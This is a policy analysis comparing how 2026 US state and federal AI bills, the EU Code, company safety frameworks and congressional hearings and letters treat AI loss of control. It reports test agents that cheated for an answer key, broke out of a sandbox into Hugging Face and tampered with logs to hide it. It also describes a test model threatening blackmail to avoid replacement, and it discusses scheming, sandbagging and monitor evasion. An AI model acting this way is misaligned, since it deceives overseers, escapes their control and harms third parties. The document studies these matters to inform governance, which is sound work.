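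Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has the broadest definition. Its "loss-of-control scenario" covers a system that pursues unintended goals, subverts its shutdown mechanism, deviates from rules set by its operators, or works beyond its intended scope. A calendar assistant that reads the wrong person's diary could fall under the last of these. The definition would cover ordinary permission failures that narrower texts miss, but it would also include a great many bugs. This breadth is less of a problem than it would be in a reporting law, because the definition mainly sets what the Department of Energy would test for before a company releases an advanced model.

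SB 53, the Kill Switch Act and the EU Code would treat an accident within an agent's permissions differently. For example, a hospital might tell an agent to free up storage, and the agent might cause a patient's death by deleting records that it had permission to delete. The agent would not have escaped, and the staff could have stopped it at any time. Under SB 53, the death would satisfy the injury condition, but it is doubtful that anyone lost control of the model. The Kill Switch Act has a separate category for harmful unintended conduct, but that category requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The EU Code is the most likely to require a report, since its deadlines depend on the type of harm and a single death is enough.

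### When does harm matter?

The injury condition in the state laws applies to stolen weights as well as loss of control. Suppose a model copies its weights to a rented server, and a technician finds and deletes the copy before anyone runs it. In California, New York and Illinois, the clause on exfiltration would not require a report, because it covers only incidents that result in death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report the incident only if another clause applied, most plausibly the one on deception. That clause does not require an injury, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

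The FRONTIER Act's exfiltration clause has no injury condition either, so the act would require a report of the same event within 72 hours. The EU Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes exfiltrated weights, according to Kodama and Chen. The Kill Switch Act would give the company 15 days, but only if the model had been pursuing an unintended goal.

The state laws also have a shorter deadline for emergencies, which gives a developer 24 hours to alert the authorities if it finds that a "critical safety incident" could soon kill or seriously injure someone. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only after it has caused death or injury. Read literally, the emergency deadline does not apply to a loss of control that is about to hurt someone for the first time. A regulator would probably want to be alerted anyway, and most companies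 would presumably do so.

Readers who rely on summaries may get the reporting condition wrong. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum chart, gives the California wording as death, bodily injury "or loss of property". The codified text reprinted by Counsel Stack does not mention property in that clause. If it did, an agent that deleted a company's database could trigger a report without hurting anyone.

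There is a reasonable case for the injury condition, since it gives companies a fairly clear line and spares a small state office from reading about every software fault. But it means the office learns about near misses only when a company volunteers them. Near misses are useful because they reveal a weakness before anyone is harmed, and for a risk that has rarely materialised, they may be most of the available evidence. The FRONTIER Act would collect more of them, though without a definition of "loss of control", companies might disagree about what to report.

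### The return of the kill switch

SB 1047's shutdown requirement was among its most controversial provisions. CSIS, whose analysis covers developments up to June 2026, concluded that the idea had lost support, since none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained it. The following month, Lieu's office announced a bill in Congress to require a kill switch (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

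The announcement describes an OpenAI model that "went rogue, escaped its testing sandbox". Neither "rogue" nor "escape" appears in the bill, and "kill switch" appears only in the title. The text reads more like a set of rules for operating a web service. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require that covered companies be able to do four things:

1. stop a model from producing output
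2. end users' access to it
3. suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk
4. shut it down

The department would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to take into account that switching off a model might itself disrupt critical infrastructure, which SB 1047 would have required developers to consider too. A hospital or power company may depend on the system that the government wants to stop, a problem that a prison warden doesn't face when recapturing a prisoner.

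If the department determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

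The bill would require a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of what the model did, so that investigators could examine them. This also differs from the usual escape story, which ends with the keepers recapturing or destroying the captive.

The power would cover only AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. An unreleased model might fall outside the bill, because the definition of a covered company refers to technology that the company makes available to third parties. The required capability would also do little about copies outside the company's control. SB 1047 had the same limit, because it defined a full shutdown in terms of models that the developer controlled.

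Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count either. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as taking place "in a controlled environment". The exclusion means companies do not have to report misbehaviour they set out to provoke. But the bill does not make clear whether an incident still counts as testing once the agent has reached computers outside the test, as happened in the case that prompted the announcement. SB 53's exclusion is narrower and covers only deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

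### Duties that fit no escape story

Much of what these laws cover has nothing to do with a captive breaking out. Large developers in California must describe how they keep unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The most obvious threats are foreign spies, criminals and employees. Kodama and Chen report that the EU Code also requires protection against insiders, and that it counts a model copying itself out as an insider threat. The model here resembles an employee with a valid pass more than a zoo animal or a prisoner, much like the authorised personnel whom a House subcommittee in 1984 identified as the greatest threat to government computers.

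The escape metaphor also leaves out internal use. A company may run its most capable model for months on its own research before releasing it, and the model can do damage there without crossing any boundary. All three states require large developers to send regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from such use. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* gives New York's version. The Illinois act also requires developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" inside the company. That wording suggests something close to a rebellious captive, but the remedy is better supervision of a system already in use.

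Audits test whether a company does what it has promised. Illinois will require an independent audit every year. The FRONTIER Act would too, and it would add continuing assessments, by government-licensed verifiers, of both internal use and released models. The assessments would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both measured over three years. According to CSIS, California added a requirement for third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill passed. A draft published by the New York State Senate included annual audits and protection for employees who report dangers, but the bill the legislature passed had neither.

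California and Illinois protect whistleblowers. A company may not retaliate against staff responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. Signatories to the EU Code make a similar promise not to retaliate. Gluck notes that New York's final law has no such protection. The premise of these rules is that the company itself may ignore or hide a danger. In the escape metaphor, by contrast, the company is a keeper who may be careless but always shares the public's interest in containing the system.

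What regulators can learn about the causes of an incident depends partly on what the report must include. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. Signatories to the EU Code must provide a root-cause analysis, a description of the chain of events, and the corrective measures they have taken or recommend. An Illinois developer could meet the state's requirements without explaining whether a model got out of control because of its own conduct, an overly broad permission, or a setting nobody had checked.

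## How do AI companies' safety frameworks describe the danger?

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework, but companies were writing them before any law required it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The frameworks use the escape metaphor less than one might expect. Most of their misuse thresholds concern people who use a model to do harm, and most of their security rules concern theft. Where they discuss a model that works against its developer, they increasingly describe sabotage from inside the company. Their main weakness is that most thresholds measure a model's abilities and leave out the access that people have given it.

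### From a capability to a safeguard

A typical framework names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, describes how to test for it, and lists the safeguards a company needs once a model gets there. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, shows how this could work for hacking:

1. The capability is carrying out damaging cyberattacks autonomously, for no more than human experts would cost.
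2. The threshold is a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.
3. The test consists of such challenges. The company must try to bring out the model's full ability, since a half-hearted test would make it look safer than it is.
4. The safeguards come in two stages. Before developing such a model, the company needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

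Real thresholds are usually less exact. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified the Critical safeguards. Specifying them became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

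It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In a February 2026 entry in its policy's running history, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Ruling this out required more subjective judgement than the company liked. That November, Anthropic decided it had met the newer version of this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

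### Who does the harm?

The table compares how the three best-known frameworks treat five dangers. METR's comparison is from December 2025, so Google DeepMind may have changed its wording since.

| Danger | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misuse the model | Two thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks | Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
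| Someone steals the weights | Protection against outsiders and, at the highest threshold, employees | Security controls from the High level up | Security measures for the weights |
| The model undermines oversight | A threshold for possible "sabotage" | A "research category", still under study | Thresholds for "misalignment" |
| The model replicates itself | No threshold of its own since 2024 | A "research category", still under study | Not listed as a separate threat |
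| AI greatly speeds up AI research | A threshold | A threshold, under "AI self-improvement" | A threshold |

Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause harm. A model that teaches a novice to make a biological weapon is doing what its user asked, and it does not need to escape to do so. Meta's framework, as METR describes it, covers only misuse. Its thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and it has no category for loss of control over a model.

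Rules on weight security treat the model as something valuable that a person might steal. METR found such rules in eleven of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers also guard against their own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO". Better security would also help against a model copying its own weights, but these passages usually describe theft by people.

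Autonomous replication is the threat that most resembles an escape. METR defines it as the ability of models to copy themselves across servers, manage their own deployment and earn enough money to keep running. The definition would still apply if a model did this on a criminal's instructions. Only one of the twelve companies, the coding start-up Magic, lists autonomous replication by name among its main threats.

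Anthropic and OpenAI have both made replication less prominent in their frameworks. Anthropic's policy originally made it a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company changed this to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify the stricter safeguards. OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy" as one of its main categories. The 2025 version moved autonomous replication to its research categories, which The Decoder describes as risks that OpenAI does not yet understand or know how to test well enough. These categories also include bypassing safeguards and "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test.

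A model that undermines oversight may have something like a captive's will, but it often has no reason to leave. METR describes "deceptive alignment" as a model appearing to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing its own. Such a model is more like an embezzling accountant than a prisoner, because the accountant needs to keep the job. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage covers a similar case, focusing in the near term on AI systems used heavily inside AI companies. These systems could manipulate their successors' training or the evidence of whether they are safe. Under the policy, a system need not choose this aim for itself, since people might direct it towards sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently".

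Google DeepMind's misalignment thresholds depend, in essence, on whether a model can reason about its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. Microsoft's framework covers "advanced autonomy", which includes automated AI research. The framework of Elon Musk's xAI divides risks into malicious use and "loss of control", and relies more than most on numerical benchmarks. Of these labels, "loss of control" is the most compatible with the image of AI as a captive, but it also covers failures other than escape.

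Journalists sometimes added the image of a captive AI when they reported on these frameworks. OpenAI wrote that AI self-improvement could "create new challenges for human control of AI systems". Fortune (2025) described this as the possibility that models would "self-improve and escape human control". Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described the research categories as including whether a model can "seek to replicate itself or prevent shutdowns". Neither account is badly wrong, but both attribute more intent to the model than OpenAI's sentence does.

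### Safety levels borrowed from biology

Anthropic's original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it said it modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic put off defining the higher levels.

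The laboratory analogy introduced graded barriers, which become stricter as what they contain becomes more dangerous. It also introduced the idea of a facility standard. Just as a laboratory must have the right equipment and procedures before it works with a dangerous virus, Anthropic promised to have its safeguards ready before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the company would pause if it could not do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the promise "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures.

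Anthropic's 2023 policy, the first of these frameworks, explicitly used the escape metaphor. It gave two examples of "containment risks": a thief using a stolen model to make weapons of mass destruction, and a model escaping autonomously while the company was using it internally. In the second example, the model is a captive with a will of its own, an idea that did not come from biosafety.

The analogy fits AI poorly in two ways. Biologists usually know which microbe they are handling and can look up the right level, while an AI company has to discover what its model can do, sometimes after training is finished. A laboratory also tries never to release its viruses, but an AI company makes most of its money by giving millions of people access to its models. Anthropic therefore needed rules for safe release as well as secure storage, and the biosafety levels offered little help with release.

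Anthropic has since taken much of the analogy apart:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | "ASL" now refers only to sets of safeguards, no longer to models as well. Separate capability thresholds determine when the company needs them. |
| March 2025 | The company drops its commitment to define the tests for the next level in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". |
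| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. For the threshold at which AI can fully automate entry-level AI research, the company says the main danger is generally sabotage by AI inside the company, not theft. |
| February 2026 | A complete rewrite stops prescribing a list of controls for each future level. Developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low. |

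Anthropic still uses ASL-3 as a name for its current protections, but it now calls fixed lists for future models "overly rigid". This criticism is reasonable, since a list written in 2023 could hardly have anticipated the agents of 2026. However, outsiders can check a list more easily than an argument, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

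The rewrite also weakened the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Biosafety differs here too, because a well-run laboratory protects its neighbours even if other laboratories are careless. The argument is reasonable, but it also serves the interests of a company that would prefer not to pause. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is "contained", a word that here describes the risk rather than the model.

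### What a capability test cannot tell you

Suppose two accounting firms use the same model as an agent. One lets it prepare payments for a clerk to approve, and the other lets it send the money itself. If the agent misreads an invoice, only the second firm can lose its savings overnight. That risk comes from the agent's permissions, which a capability test doesn't measure, so the model's score is the same at both firms.

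OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the Astra model meets the Critical threshold because, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The threshold takes that access for granted. Meeting it shows what Astra could do if someone gave it those tools, but not who has given it which tools or whether they meant to.

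Companies have good reasons to measure capabilities this way. Someone can change a permission in a minute, and a thief who steals the weights can run the model with any tools they like. A company that judged a model only by its current settings would underestimate both dangers. Capability also affects how much a mistake matters. An accidental internet connection is a much more serious problem if the model can break into companies' computer systems than if it can barely write a program. A company can therefore use capability tests to decide how careful to be with its settings, but it still has to check the settings separately.

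The tests themselves need such checks, as the break-ins during testing in 2026 showed. To find out whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, a company has to ask it to hack something, which is risky if the test environment turns out to be connected to the internet. Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for hacking, although a model that is expert at hacking and has too much access might still fall under its sabotage threshold.

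The frameworks are about catastrophe, so it may be too much to expect them to cover smaller failures. Anthropic's policy covers only the most severe risks and leaves other harms to its usage rules and other work, so an agent that deletes one company's database is outside its scope. But the same weakness in a company's permissions could allow a small accident with today's model and a much larger one with its successor.

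### Where the frameworks do deal with access

Anthropic's policy now partly addresses this criticism. Its main table sets out "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for sabotage covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". The same model can therefore be below the threshold in one job and above it in another. The recommended safeguards include dividing up internal systems, restricting what AI models can do in them, reviewing code and monitoring the models' behaviour.

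These are recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it expects to meet but cannot guarantee. For this threshold, it commits more firmly to describing its models, monitoring and the remaining risk in a report every three to six months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers sandboxing during training, testing and internal use. For the threshold on automated research, the company also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. The policy counts both people and AI systems as insiders, much as the EU Code does.

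Anthropic's older plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, were more specific about everyday security. Researchers would get only the privileges they needed. Access to the weights would be temporary and require a colleague's approval, and the company would regularly audit its cloud systems for misconfigurations. Security agencies now give similar advice about agents. But the plans were not binding. They were mostly about keeping employees and intruders away from the model, so a company could follow all of them and still give an agent full access to its email.

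OpenAI's framework also covers internal use. According to the forum analysis, a High rating for cybersecurity probably requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 requires safety reviews for large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed to go further, and promised to revise its framework to better reflect "the environments in which [models] operate".

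METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It describes these safeguards as measures to prevent unauthorised use of a model's dangerous capabilities. They limit what users can get out of a model, which is different from limiting what an agent can access on a user's behalf.

METR's example safety framework, which draws mainly on the EU Code, has the developer consider a model's "affordances", or the opportunities its surroundings give it. These include its tools, a lack of oversight and inadequate infrastructure security. The developer would also run at least a light round of tests before giving a model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for important internal operations. Under these rules, a plan to connect a model to the company's payment system would prompt a new assessment even if the model had not changed. METR does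 not present the example as an ideal framework or claim that its safeguards would be sufficient.

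## What do lawmakers and witnesses say in hearings and letters?

Lawmakers use more imagery in speech than in statutes, but hardly anyone at the Senate's first big hearing on chatbots, in May 2023, described an AI system escaping. Such language became common in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Members of Congress then wrote of models that "escaped", "broke out" or "went rogue", although most of their questions were about what the company had done.

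### Genies, bombs and a film clip

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the first hearing on 16 May 2023. Its witnesses were OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry. On 25 June 2025, the House select committee on China heard from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, and defence strategist Thomas Mahnken. The comparisons below come from a rush transcript of the Senate hearing (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023) and the official record of the House hearing (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

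| Hearing | Comparison | Who made it | What it stood for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The printing press or the atom bomb | Senator Josh Hawley; Altman hoped for the printing press | The good or harm the technology might do to society |
| 2023 | Bulls in a china shop | Marcus; Senator Richard Blumenthal preferred "a bomb" | Powerful systems that nobody can rely on |
| 2023 | A genie out of its bottle | Senator Cory Booker; Marcus warned of "more genies yet to come" | The spread of AI around the world; for Marcus, also future machines that improve themselves |
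| 2023 | Pandora's box | Blumenthal | Problems that a new agency would not solve by itself |
| 2023 | A nuclear power plant | Senator Lindsey Graham | Something nobody should build without a licence |
| 2023 | Horses leaving a barn | Marcus | Products released to 100 million people before anyone finds the risks |
| 2025 | *The Matrix* | Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi | An AI army out of human control |
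| 2025 | "Summoning the demon" | Beall, describing how AI's own architects talk | Superintelligence that people cannot control |
| 2025 | The space race and the Cold War | Representative John Moolenaar, the chairman | Competition with China |
| 2025 | The Manhattan Project | Representative Ritchie Torres | A race to build superintelligence first |

Booker's genie stood for the technology as a whole, which had already spread too far to recall, and Marcus's horses stood for commercial products that the company itself would let out of the barn. Neither image described a machine breaking out. Senator Chris Coons likewise asked how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to be "let go into the wild".

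Altman came closest to describing an escape. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules, one of Altman's was that a model must pass safety tests before release. One example was testing whether a model could copy itself and "exfiltrate into the wild". The transcript is garbled here, but the meaning is clear enough. Earlier, Altman had urged senators to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as "a tool, not a creature".

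The senators mostly worried about other things. Near the end, Hawley listed the dangers he had heard about: lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. At least six senators compared AI to social media, which they thought Congress had regulated too late or not at all. Kennedy did raise the possibility of AI killing everyone, but he was talking about a "berserk wing" of the AI community that might use it to do so.

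Marcus's warning best anticipated the failures of 2026. AutoGPT, a program that let a language model use the internet and work with source code, frightened him, and he wanted an outside agency to check such products for security risks. He later told Blumenthal that internet access was probably fine for searching but more worrying once systems could do "more intrusive things", such as ordering equipment. He was concerned about what systems were permitted to do, and he explained this without comparing AI to a captive.

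By 2025, the imagery was more dramatic. Krishnamoorthi, the House committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described it as "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". The analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Congress Asks Better Questions*, took this as a literal warning of a machine uprising. *The Matrix* (1999) is an odd choice for an escape story, since its machines already rule the world and keep most humans captive. Within a few sentences, Krishnamoorthi moved on to China's push for human-level AI, and then to a bill that would require such AI to be aligned with human values and obey the law.

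Clark described a test in which Anthropic told its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company, then gave it emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark classed this as an accident risk, meaning an action that the system's creators did not intend, and stressed that it had happened only in an extreme experiment. Representative Neal Dunn worried that "my computer could turn on me" and use his banking data. Dunn's worry fits the experiment better than *The Matrix* does, because Claude misused information that the testers had given it and did not have to escape from anywhere to do so.

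Torres then questioned his own comparison, asking Clark whether the Manhattan Project was a false analogy. Clark thought it partly was, because private companies had built frontier AI, but he agreed that the United States should secure the necessary energy and computing power at home.

A third hearing took place on 4 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. According to Tech Policy Press, the chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called agentic AI "an entirely new attack surface". An attack surface is all the places where an intruder could get in, so in this metaphor the danger comes from outside. Written testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described human attackers, a suspected Chinese-linked group, who had used agents as tools against Asian technology firms.

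### The letters to OpenAI

Ten days after the disclosure, that subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, wrote to Altman (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent a much longer letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that OpenAI's reply was insufficient. Blumenthal (2026) wrote on 9 September, and Hawley wrote the same week.

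Representative Ted Lieu's website carried two articles. The first, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), names no author and refers to Lieu in the third person, so the words may not be his. The second, *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), is an opinion piece under his own name.

The table shows whether the main verbs in each text describe actions by the model (it broke out, hid or attacked) or by the company (it failed to notice, kept testing or withheld something).

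| Text | Words closest to the escape picture | Subject of the main verbs | What the writers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogles and Ramirez, 31 July | Models "escaping a testing environment" | The models, then OpenAI | A briefing on how OpenAI secures and monitors its tests |
| "Cages" article, 6 August | "Escaping their cages" | The models, then companies and Congress | A kill switch, audits and incident reports |
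| House Democrats, 10 August | "Loose on the internet"; "broke out" | Both, in turn | The logs and answers to 23 questions |
| Lieu, 14 August | "Broke out of the sandbox" | The model | A kill switch |
| Casar, 2 September | Agents "breached OpenAI's internet boundary" | OpenAI, except in the account of the attack | The logs and the answers still missing |
| Blumenthal, 9 September | "Escaped containment" | The agents in the account, OpenAI in most questions | Answers about audits, disclosure and a new model's release |
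| Hawley, same week | "AI models going rogue" | OpenAI, in the passages that reporters quoted | Answers to 16 questions, and company records |

Most of the letters describe what the models did but ask about the company's actions. This is partly because only the company can answer a letter, so any letter to Altman was bound to ask what OpenAI did, whatever its writer thought about the agents. The choice of questions is better evidence of the lawmakers' views, since they asked about more than how the models got out and how OpenAI would prevent it from happening again.

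The House Democrats went well beyond that, with 23 questions. By a rough count, 13 are mainly about what OpenAI knew, decided or neglected, six are mainly about what the models did, and the rest are mixed. The signatories asked whether anyone had warned the company, and whether it left test systems unmonitored by default. They asked which tools, credentials and network access the models had that a public version would not. They also asked for the task instructions and "scoring incentives", which might explain why the models cheated. An investigator could use the answers to tell an excessive permission from a faulty barrier or a badly designed reward.

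Some of their other questions take seriously the idea that a model might act like a captive trying to escape. They asked whether any model had left notes or code for later models to find, and whether agents had described how to free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, as Reuters had reported. These questions were reasonable, because if a model had done either, checking the network settings would not be enough.

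Three weeks later, Casar put more of the blame on OpenAI. He wrote that its reply had revealed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices", and that its own security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July without anyone halting the tests. Failing to act on warnings is a different problem from agents being good at escaping. But Casar also wrote that the agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs, and that none of them had alerted a human.

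Sen. Richard Blumenthal's press release and letter differ in emphasis. The headline of his office's press release, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, continues with how "AI agents Went Rogue". In the letter, Blumenthal used the phrase "escaped containment" in the first of seven questions, but the last five are entirely about OpenAI's conduct. He asked whether the company had restricted an outside audit, when its board's safety committee had learned of the breaches, and why it had released GPT-6 Astra knowing the model was harder to monitor.

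Hawley combined OpenAI's conduct and the risk of human extinction in one investigation. He called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after problems appeared and complained that it had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. He promised to examine the hacking together with "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", CyberScoop reports. In Axios' *Scoop*, he also cites three Anthropic researchers who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. These are very different matters to investigate, although Hawley could reply that a company's carelessness might lead to human extinction.

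The title of the "cages" article describes AI models in general as escaping, but the text calls the two companies' incidents "markedly different". Only OpenAI's models had to break out of anything. The article quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher, who said vulnerable systems were now so easy to find that an AI system could "accidentally discover them". That is a reason to repair those systems, whether or not anyone builds a kill switch.

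A kill switch also works only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI took days to notice its incident, and Anthropic found its own by reviewing old tests. The article's title mentions only the kill switch, but its text also mentions bills on audits and incident reporting, which address the problem of noticing incidents.

Lieu's opinion piece makes the model the subject almost throughout. It says the model "decided" that the fastest way to pass was to find the answer key, "so it broke out of the sandbox". The wording suggests a jailbreak, but the motive matches OpenAI's own account. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), which opposes the bill, describes the bill as inspired by science-fiction scenarios. That is unfair to the bill's immediate origins, since Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced it in response to a real break-in.

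Ogles and Ramirez noted, as few others did, that the guardrails on AI models can fail to stop misuse and can also prevent defenders from using the models to investigate an attack. Tightening every restriction would hinder defenders further.

### "Rogue AI" in the Senate

Hawley's investigation led to a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" on 30 September 2026, before the Senate homeland security subcommittee he chairs. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

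Three of the witnesses mainly described agents that people might be unable to control. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents in the test had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. They had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of this more ambitious effort. If he is right, stronger containment might have protected Hugging Face without stopping the cheating.

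Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, warned of "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing other goals. "These are our warning shots," he told the senators. A warning shot is normally a deliberate miss, but Hobbhahn meant a near miss: "Next time, we may not be so lucky." He mostly proposed forms of inspection. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn wanted independent researchers to have employee-level access throughout development, and models to keep human-readable records of their reasoning.

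Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was only partly English and not fully understandable. He thought training another model to translate it would be a "very brittle solution". Even if a company kept a model perfectly confined to its sandbox, it might still not know what the model was planning.

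Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed a future in which companies put "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs". He expected future swarms of agents to be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies disclose to outsiders their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to alignment and control.

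Hawley also spoke of AI as a defective product. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, calling this a standard doctrine of American law. He mocked AI executives who announce that "our product is out of control" and then deny responsibility for it. Although Hawley had put the word "rogue" in the hearing's title, he saw how it could help a company. Calling an agent rogue implies that it has broken with whoever was in charge of it, so that person begins to look like another victim.

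Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that criminal laws usually depend on proving what a human intended, which is hard when an agent chose the method. He therefore asked Congress to consider strict liability, which would make a company pay for physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure even if nobody proved it was at fault. A court could then make the developer pay without deciding whether an agent had schemed or a technician had left a port open.

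The Hugging Face break-in would probably not meet those conditions, since it was a computer intrusion and nobody reported an injury. Ohm's other proposal, which fits the break-in better, was to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an agent commits a cyberattack. Congress passed the forerunner of that hacking law after *WarGames*. Existing law on negligence, product liability or unfair practices might already cover some cases, but Ohm expected "a lot of confusing case law". The day before, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had begun testing one existing law by suing OpenAI under California's computer-access statute. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

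Hawley had raised liability before the incident, asking Altman at the 2023 hearing, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus replied that lawsuits could take a decade or more and that existing laws had gaps. By October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy were planning a bill with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack others.

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment from hackers, gave the most ordinary testimony. He said AI was not necessarily inventing new attacks on such equipment but "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had pointed an attacker towards the network that runs a water utility's machinery, then rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He added that many small American utilities lack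 the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

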